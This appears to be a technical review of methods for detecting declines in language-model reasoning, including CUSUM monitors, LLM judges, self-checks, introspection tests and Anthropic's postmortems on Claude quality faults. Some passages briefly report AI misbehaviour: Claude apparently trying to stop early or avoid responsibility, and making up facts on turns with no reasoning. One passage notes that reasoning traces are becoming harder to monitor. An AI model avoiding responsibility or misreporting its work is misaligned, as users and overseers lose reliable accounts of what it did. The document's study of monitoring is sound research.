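Other results are mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that accuracy falls as the judged text gets longer on some data sets but not on others. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no clear trend with length for a small Qwen model on the automatically generated part of Who&When, though the exact step where the error occurred was especially hard to find in very long hand-crafted records.

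How the judge reads a long record also seems to matter. Deng and colleagues split each record into segments and had the model read one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. Without splitting, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Even with splitting, accuracy was only 17.2% on records of 33 to 130 steps. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, notes that statistical methods trained on past records handle long records better but usually can't identify the exact step.

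Judges therefore probably decline on long inputs, as the models they judge do, but these studies can't show by how much, because they compare different records. A clean test would put the same error into a short and a long version of one record.

### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of self-correction, found that models often did worse after reviewing their answers without being told whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%, but only when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising, and an operator who had those answers would not need the review.

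Agents from 2025 and 2026 repair many of their own mistakes. In a sample of 50 failed records, Qi and colleagues found that the agents had later repaired 205 (62%) of the 331 non-decisive errors. Counting the decisive errors as unrepaired lowers the share to 54%. Some of the repairs probably followed an error message from a tool, which is a form of outside feedback. The human annotators agreed only moderately about which errors the agents had repaired.

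*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. In 31% of the 95 runs, something flagged a departure from the correct course, but no response removed the faulty information. Because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered, it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes overall.

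Models correct a failed run more easily when they are told it failed. Qi and colleagues had GLM-5.1 repeat its failed tasks with a diagnosis written by another model, which raised its overall success rate from 78% to 89%. With a diagnosis from a simple prompt, the rate rose to 87%. The second attempt itself may explain part of both gains, since the team did not test a repeat without a diagnosis. In a harder test, the agent worked on new tasks with lessons from old failures. Success rose by 5.7 points with the more elaborate method and 0.3 points with the simple prompt, so the quality of the diagnosis seems to matter more when the agent can't retry the same task.

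### Can a model report on its internal state?

An operator could ask the model whether its reasoning has worsened, but the answer would be useful only if the model had some access to its own internal state.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a simpler ability. He inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model while it was working, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when none had been injected.

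With rates like these, a report is strong evidence that a concept was injected, but silence is very weak evidence that none was. If half of all trials contain an injected concept and the model reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to about 44%. The experiment also tests only whether a model notices a single injected concept. Worse reasoning may not produce a comparable pattern, so success in this test does not show that a model can report a decline in its reasoning.

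### When the checker has declined too

A model that checks its own work uses the same weights and usually the same context as when it made the mistake, so whatever made its reasoning worse may also make its checking worse.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its self-check flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The self-check then flags 135 answers in total and misses 10 errors. Under stress, the model gets 300 answers wrong, and the self-check flags only 40% of those, while still flagging 10% of the right ones. It now flags 190 answers and misses 180 errors. An operator who watched only the number of flagged answers would see it rise by about 40% and greatly underestimate the decline, because missed errors have increased eighteenfold.

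Checking can be easier than solving. Calculating the stock of warehouse B requires every relevant entry in the ledger, while checking the entry for the 40 crates requires only that entry and the user's message at turn 7. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) makes this argument about judging whether a reply respects something said earlier in a conversation, and reports close agreement between a model judge and two human annotators. That task is narrow, and the judge knows what to look for. In a long record, much of the difficulty is finding the two lines that conflict, so checking may be only slightly easier until someone has narrowed the search.

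A fresh context can restore some independence, for instance if a new copy of the model is given the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 4 gained more from rechecking its work after the Shakespeare text was removed, which supports this approach. The operator should not rely on a summary written by the original assistant, because it could repeat the mistake about warehouse C.

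A new copy has the same weights, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar part codes. A different model is a better choice for catching such errors, provided it does not share the weakness. Some evidence suggests that models can differ in this way. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that the answers irrelevant text changed in one model were unrelated to those it changed in another.

A reasoning trace also might not show the computation that produced the answer, so a judge could approve every written step and still know little about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Tool calls are stronger evidence of what an agent did, because the software records them as they happen. If the assistant wrote that it had credited the crates to warehouse B but its call to the stock database named warehouse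 C, a judge could find the error by comparing the two.

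## Can a decline be caught while it is happening?

A score that is too noisy to judge a single answer can still reveal a decline if an operator follows it over many answers. The operator first needs a reference period, a stretch in which the system worked normally, to learn the score's usual level and how much it varies by chance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of such a monitor. At each time t, the operator computes a statistic Wₜ from the scores so far, and the alarm comes at

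τ = min{t : Wₜ > b},

the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold b. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays.

### Window averages and CUSUM

The simplest statistic is a window average, the mean of the most recent scores. A long window smooths out chance variation, but after a sudden drop it still contains many of the earlier, better scores. The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) dates from 1954 and has no fixed window. It adds up shortfalls until they pass a threshold:

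Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − k) − xₜ).

Here xₜ is the latest score, μ₀ is the average in the reference period, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The alarm comes when the sum Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Because Sₜ can't fall below zero, a run of good scores doesn't offset a later drop.

Suppose staff check ten answers a day from an assistant that normally gets 80% right. They choose k = 0.10 and h = 0.40, so the sum rises on any day when fewer than 70% of the answers are right.

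| Day | Share correct | 0.70 − share | CUSUM | Average of last four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 | |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| 6 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.650 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 (alarm) | 0.575 |

The poor result on day 3 has no lasting effect, because a normal day follows it. The poor results from day 5 onward add up, and the rule raises an alarm on day 8. If accuracy stays at 80% and the answers are independent, this rule raises a false alarm roughly once in 600 days. If accuracy falls to 60%, the rule takes about five days on average to raise an alarm.

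Smaller drops take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host open-weight models, and finds that the delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the drop in accuracy. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy the operator wants to detect. Each wrong answer adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) to a running sum, and each right answer adds ln(p₁/p₀), which is negative. Dividing the threshold by the average amount added per answer after the drop gives a rough estimate of the delay. With the paper's threshold of ln 100, or 4.6, a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 44 checked answers to detect, and a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 163.

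To reduce the number of answers people must check, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with judgements from another model. In one test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, received harder prompts from step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for an existing method. The improvement is modest, since the model had already been over the limit for about 220 steps.

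CUSUM can also run on signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) learn what healthy runs look like, then add up how surprising an agent's later behaviour is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned version of CUSUM within a single answer. This detector responds 11 to 13 tokens after a fabricated passage begins, compared with 31 for a simpler detector at the same false-alarm rate. Those delays are measured only on the passages that the detector catches.

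### Accuracy over 100 turns

Şenol's experiments are the most direct test of whether monitoring could warn of a decline within one conversation. In the second of his two studies, he built 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each turn contained new events and one question, and a program calculated the exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 dialogues under two conditions. The context held either the full transcript or only the current message and a correct summary, from the program, of the state so far.

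| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the transcript, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns. Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the verified summary than with the transcript. Harder questions can't explain the gap, because it also appeared in dialogues that stayed easy throughout. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

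The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies the correct state all at once. Şenol's first study, on 48 short arithmetic problems, changed only whether the model's own replies stayed in the context. Besides the drop in GPT-4o-mini, he found that Mistral-7B went from 17 correct answers to 3, often because it responded to the last message as if more information were still to come. Llama 4 Scout went from 46 to 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

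The size of the collapse may also be specific to weak models. Şenol left out Gemma 4 31B because even his hardest questions were too easy for it. A summary a model writes for itself would probably help less than the program's.

### Quality scores during the collapse

Şenol tracked several scores that an operator could compute without the correct answers. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same turn agree. Stability is how similar the wording of the repeated replies is. Coherence is high when consecutive reasoning steps don't contradict each other.

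For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while stability rose slightly from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of that drop came after accuracy had already collapsed, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol again explains this as the model reasoning consistently from a wrong state. An alarm for falling stability would never have gone off, and an alarm for any change in stability would not have shown whether the answers were getting better or worse.

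The evidence on repeated answers comes from this one model. Şenol's budget did not cover the extra samples for the other two, so he had no complete stability or consistency scores for them. In the first study, he had the scores for all three models, but none was detectably related to whether the model would fail at the end. He could measure consistency on only 29 of that study's 48 problems, so a weak relationship is still possible.

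He then ran five standard detectors, including CUSUM, on the scores. No score met all three requirements for an early warning: triggering an alarm before accuracy did, keeping false alarms within the set limit, and doing both in more than one model.

Part of the reason is that the conversations had no period of normal accuracy to use as a reference. Şenol had meant to define normal behaviour from the dialogues whose difficulty never changed, but accuracy started to fall at the first turn even in those. The main monitor also averaged over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so however good the signal, it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, long after the collapse had ended. An operator could instead take the reference from conversations with a verified summary, where accuracy holds up.

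Those conversations gave the detectors a fairer test. The models' accuracy fell only when Şenol made the questions harder. A detector of falling accuracy should notice that drop, even though it isn't degraded reasoning, since the tasks are no longer equally hard. Şenol tuned the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. CUSUM on accuracy caught the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 Llama dialogues and 1 of 18 Gemma dialogues. A threshold on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 Llama dialogues and 16 of the 18 Gemma dialogues, but it also flagged 6 of 12 Llama dialogues and 3 of 12 Gemma dialogues in which nothing had changed.

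In a later analysis without the forty-turn delay, Şenol compared each score with its level in turns 1 to 30. CUSUM on coherence detected 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 changes in GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemma, respectively. Coherence and accuracy both triggered alarms in 14 of the dialogues. The coherence alarm came first in only 4 of those, 3 of them with GPT-4o-mini.

Several promising signals remain untested in this setting. Şenol collected no token probabilities, so he couldn't test the jumps in entropy that Khalid and colleagues use to decide when to reset a conversation. He also didn't compute semantic entropy or compare answers given with and without the conversation's history.

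### The smallest drop one conversation can reveal

Şenol also shows that a single conversation contains too little information to reveal most drops, even if the operator knows which answers are right. Suppose accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − δ, and the operator raises an alarm when the average of n answers is below a threshold c. If the answers are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about σ/√n, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The bound then follows in three steps:

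1. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the old accuracy, so c = p₀ − 1.645σ₀/√n.
2. To catch the drop 80% of the time, the new accuracy must lie at least 0.84 standard deviations below the threshold, so p₁ ≤ c − 0.84σ₁/√n.
3. Combining the two gives δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√n.

With a starting accuracy of 0.80 and a window of 20 turns, σ₀ is 0.40. Because σ₁ depends on δ, δ has to be found by trial. A drop of 0.24 leaves an accuracy of 0.56 and a σ₁ of 0.50, which makes the right-hand side (0.66 + 0.42)/4.47, or 0.24, equal to the drop. Smaller drops will go undetected more than one time in five.

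The normal approximation makes the monitor look slightly better than it is. It sets the threshold at 0.65, so 13 or fewer right answers out of 20 trigger an alarm. At an accuracy of 80%, the exact probability of an alarm is 8.7%. Keeping that probability below 5% would require lowering the threshold to 12 right answers, which raises the smallest detectable drop to about 0.27.

If the operator pools m conversations at the same turn, n becomes 20m and the bound shrinks by a factor of √m. Checking at every turn makes the bound larger, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. The table shows the bound for a single check and for 67 checks that share the 5%. The last column shows the drops that the detectors caught about 80% of the time in Şenol's simulations.

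| Conversations pooled | Answers in the window | Bound, one check | Bound, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The planned changes in Şenol's dialogues lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so his detectors had little chance of catching them in single conversations. Even allowing for this, coherence and stability were poor signals because they moved too little or in the wrong direction, and a larger sample would only measure those movements more precisely.

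### Pooling conversations

Pooling worked better in Şenol's own data. When he averaged accuracy over six dialogues at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of planned change in both Llama and Gemma, but it also raised a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams where nothing had changed. Four streams are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If n unchanged streams produce no alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two streams and 22% for twelve. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% would take 59 unchanged streams with no alarms.

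The right way to group answers depends on the suspected cause of the decline. If the operator suspects conversation length, they should pool answers from the same turn of many conversations, such as the fiftieth, regardless of date. If they suspect a change to the model or its software, they should pool answers from the same day, regardless of turn.

Pooling can also hide a decline that affects only some conversations. If accuracy falls by 0.30 in one conversation out of six, the pooled average falls by 0.05, half the smallest drop the operator could detect. In the warehouse example, the operator might learn that ledgers in general go wrong after turn 20, but not that this ledger has the 40 crates in the wrong place.

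### Asking again without the history

To check one conversation, the operator can ask the model the same question in a context without its earlier replies and compare the two answers. The share of questions on which the answers differ, called the disagreement rate, is always at least as large as the difference between the two accuracies. If the answers differ on 3% of questions, keeping the earlier replies lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The operator can conclude this without knowing any of the correct answers.

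High disagreement is harder to interpret, because some answers change by chance and others improve with the history. In Şenol's first study, only the run without the model's earlier replies succeeded in 34 of 144 pairs, and only the run with them succeeded in 5. The answers therefore differed in at least 39 pairs (27%), while the net loss was 29 (20%). An operator would want a reference period for the disagreement rate too, and could then run CUSUM on that rate.

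The comparison also cannot detect errors that both contexts share, such as a wrong number of crates in the user's message. Where software can maintain the state, as in a ledger, it makes more sense to keep it there and send it with every request, as Şenol recommends. The prompt at turn 100 then shrinks from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

Şenol tested only a simpler, related method. On the arithmetic problems, he recorded whether the model was ready to answer when it couldn't see its earlier replies but still asked for more information when it could. This only modestly predicted a readiness gap at the final turn (ROC AUC 0.63), and mostly detected that the model had already fallen behind.

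### Three faults in Claude's servers

Two declines in commercial services show how monitoring works outside the laboratory. The main evidence on their causes is the company's own account, which outsiders can't fully check.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug affected some users much more than others.

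The second bug, on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third arose when new code for selecting tokens exposed a compiler fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

When three bugs degraded Claude's responses, users noticed before Anthropic did. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. Its benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause.

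Şenol's bound shows how hard the first bug would have been to detect from average accuracy. If normal accuracy is 80% and every misrouted request gets a wrong answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers accuracy by 0.64 percentage points. A single check with the same error rates as before needs about 24,000 scored answers to detect that drop. With 16% misrouted, accuracy falls by 12.8 points and about 70 answers are enough. Many misrouted requests probably still got good answers, so both sample sizes are too low. Comparing results by server type would have shown a larger drop on the affected servers, but someone would have had to think of dividing the data that way.

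Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes.

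| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning, unless the user changed the setting |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, since Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The second change had a bug. The software should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

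This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Once Anthropic began investigating, finding the cause took more than a week. When the company later had two of its models review the faulty code, with the related code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

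The third change added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a drop of three percentage points from a starting accuracy of 80%, the bound requires about 1,100 scored answers to detect it. Running the same tasks with and without the line and comparing the results task by task, as in the first section's design, could reduce that number.

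Users again noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company began looking into their reports in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems. As in 2025, overlapping changes affecting different parts of the traffic looked like general inconsistency. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, observes that the faults were in the harness around the models, not in the models themselves. Users experienced the same effect as if the models had been at fault.

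Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the standing instructions. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go out gradually, after a longer trial period. More Anthropic staff will use the public version of the product instead of a test version.

Independent monitoring is possible but expensive. An outside tracker runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, and its maker acknowledged on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the daily results are too imprecise to be very useful. Weekly totals are more sensitive. At 80% accuracy, the smallest detectable drop is about 15 percentage points with 50 independent answers and between 5 and 6 with 350. Early in 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, which is plausible with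 about 1,500 answers. In another Hacker News thread, an Anthropic engineer confirmed a separate fault in Claude Code that lasted from 26 to 28 January.

According to one commenter, the same tracker showed no problem by early April, although the lower default effort and the deletion bug were both still in place. The tracker may not have been sensitive enough. Also, a benchmark that starts a new session for every task and never pauses for an hour could not have triggered the bug.

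### The audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports her claim, based on an audit, that the product had become worse since about February 2026. The developer Ben Vanik, posting as benvanik (2026), also shared the text of the audit in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. He says Claude wrote it from his data, which included 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls.

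| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The audit attributes these changes to shorter reasoning. Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning in March, so the audit estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. Where both the signature and the reasoning were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month and about 600 in mid-March.

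These measures suit monitoring because a customer can compute them from stored logs without knowing whether the code was right. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, three weeks before the audit's start date for the decline. A CUSUM on this ratio might have given an early alarm.

It might also have been a false one. Over the same months, the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one. Different work can change how many files an agent needs to read, and a commenter on *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the audit, suggested that the rapidly growing code had itself become hard to maintain. The ratio had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, within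 or next to the supposedly good period, so it varied widely even then.

One of the audit's most striking figures is even weaker evidence. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to such incidents, so the lack of detections before it existed doesn't show that Claude wasn't already behaving this way.

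Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the same thread on 6 April. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length, and in early March the default effort became medium. Anthropic's later account supports the audit's broad claim that Claude Code got worse in March, partly because it reasoned less. The deletion bug also fits the complaints about forgetfulness, though it began after the period in the table.

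The account does not support the claim that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to server load. The audit inferred this from differences by time of day, but its own data partly contradicted it, since estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours. Anthropic denied to Axios that limits on computing power had led it to lower the default (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

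Part of the decline remains unexplained. The audit's author wrote on Hacker News that the sessions ran at maximum effort, with automatic adjustment of reasoning length turned off. If those settings applied throughout, the lower default could not have affected the sessions, and none of Anthropic's three changes explains the figures from 8 to 23 March. The change in workload is one possible cause.

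Another user's transcripts suggest a possible warning sign in sessions where the model chose its own reasoning length. Posting as bcherny, Cherny reported that these sessions had run at high effort, yet Claude had written no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version, and had been right on the turns with long reasoning. He suspected the model was giving some turns too little reasoning. Anthropic did not list this among the causes in its account of the three changes, published later that month.

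## Do failure detectors keep working when conditions change?

An operator usually tunes a detector on one set of answers and then relies on it for others. The new answers may involve a different task, a longer conversation or a user who wants to mislead the model. Reasoning tends to get worse in these conditions, and the detector can get worse at the same time. Şenol's CUSUM rule for accuracy, tuned on one model, missed most of the planned changes in two others. Probes also often do worse on a new task.

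### Broken rankings and misplaced thresholds

New conditions can break a detector's ranking, so that wrong answers no longer score higher than right ones. They can also shift all the scores without changing the ranking, so that the old alarm threshold flags too many answers or too few. Suppose an operator flags every answer with a suspicion score above 0.50. The table shows six answers to familiar requests and three possible results for requests about a new supplier's parts.

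| | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | ROC AUC | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| New requests, scores 0.25 higher | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.95 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| New requests, scores halved | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35 | 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| New requests, order lost | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.38 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

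When its scores are halved, the detector misses every error, although its ROC AUC is still perfect. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix this completely. If errors no longer score higher than correct answers, no threshold works well.

Instead of using a fixed threshold, the operator could always flag the third of answers with the highest scores. This would catch both errors whether the scores rose or halved, and it requires no checked answers. But the operator would flag the same number of answers even if the error rate doubled, so they could not detect a decline in accuracy by counting alarms.

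### Image classifiers under growing shift

Researchers first studied this problem systematically in image classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) altered test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. They grouped the predictions by confidence and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the alterations became stronger, for every method they tested.

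One method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. An engineer chooses the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. Another method, an ensemble, averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Across all the altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the median calibration error was 0.127 for a plain network, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 for the ensemble. On the worst quarter of the altered versions, the errors were at least 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110, respectively. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

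On ad-click data, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 for the plain network to 0.113. These data have only two classes, so dividing the logits by a constant can't change the order of the predictions. Temperature scaling therefore made only the probabilities worse, and an operator who had set a threshold on them would have had the wrong one.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared complex confidence scores with the simplest one, the probability the network assigns to its chosen class. No complex method beat the simple score across a realistic range of shifts, as measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve.

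A method that does best on familiar data can do badly on shifted data. DeepGamblers trains a network to withhold some predictions. On familiar tissue images, its score had the smallest, and so best, area of any method for that type of network, at 0.004 compared with 0.010 for the simple score. On shifted images, its area was 0.218, compared with 0.143 for the simple score. This gap doesn't only reflect how well each score ranks predictions, because the area also rises when the classifier makes more errors, and DeepGamblers changes how the classifier is trained.

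Mahalanobis distance did best when the images showed entirely unfamiliar objects, but worse than the simple score on altered versions of familiar ones. This fits Guérin and colleagues' finding that recognising unfamiliar inputs differs from recognising errors.

Part of the simple score's poor reputation may come from rounding. Very confident networks give many predictions a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked. For one network on CIFAR-10, ROC AUC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits.

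### Detector families on the same language tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same set of language model answers across 17 data sets. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were right. The table shows ROC AUC for six of the detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | What it reads | Questions | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Output | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
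| Similarity of repeated answers | Output | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| CCS | Activations | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are under the model that generated them. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers. CCS needs no labels and searches the activations for a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation.

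SAPLMA's results show how much a detector can gain from using activations, but access to activations doesn't guarantee good detection, as CCS shows. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the three families had nearly equal averages across all tasks: 0.661 for output-only methods, 0.665 for token probabilities and 0.659 for activations. The best method also depends on the model. On code from Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.64 and SAPLMA scored 0.60.

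The near-chance scores may be slightly inflated. None of the more than 500 results for the four main models is below 0.50, although many are just above it. Some should have fallen below that by chance, so the team may have reversed any ranking that scored below 0.50, as Orgad and colleagues did with their probes.

Li and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same data set, which favored trained methods such as SAPLMA. Their results therefore compare the families fairly only when the test data resemble the training data.

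### Moving a ranking to new data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They tuned detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts, and tested them on SQuAD's questions about short passages. All the answers came from LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023. The table shows the detectors' ROC AUC.

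| Method | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on features extracted from activations | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

(ReDeEP compares how much the model uses the supplied text with how much it relies on what it learned in training.)

The RAGTruth scores overstated how well the detectors worked. One of the dataset's three tasks is to turn structured data into prose, and 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's texts for that task contained unsupported claims, compared with about half of its answers on the other two. A rule that flagged every text from that task and nothing else had a ROC AUC of 0.71. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40 to 0.64 and logistic regression 0.64 to 0.69. The detectors had apparently learned partly to recognise the task, which did not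 help on SQuAD. Their real drop in performance was therefore smaller than the table suggests, but they still ended up close to chance.

Results on newer models are less bleak. *U-Space* (2026) tested detectors on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. Some trained detectors lost 10 to 22 points of ROC AUC on new data sets, ending between 0.60 and 0.69. The mass-mean direction, a simple line from the average activations of right answers to those of wrong ones, lost only 1 to 4 points. It still scored 0.69 to 0.73, though this fell to between 0.62 and 0.67 after correcting for answer length. Longer answers are often more likely to contain an error, so a detector can do fairly well by responding to length.

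*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for simpler signals. The researchers trained probes on 19 kinds of features from five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Raw activations and attention patterns did best on familiar data, but their lead shrank on new data sets, especially when the type of question changed too. Compact features, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, probably because they learned more peculiarities of the training data.

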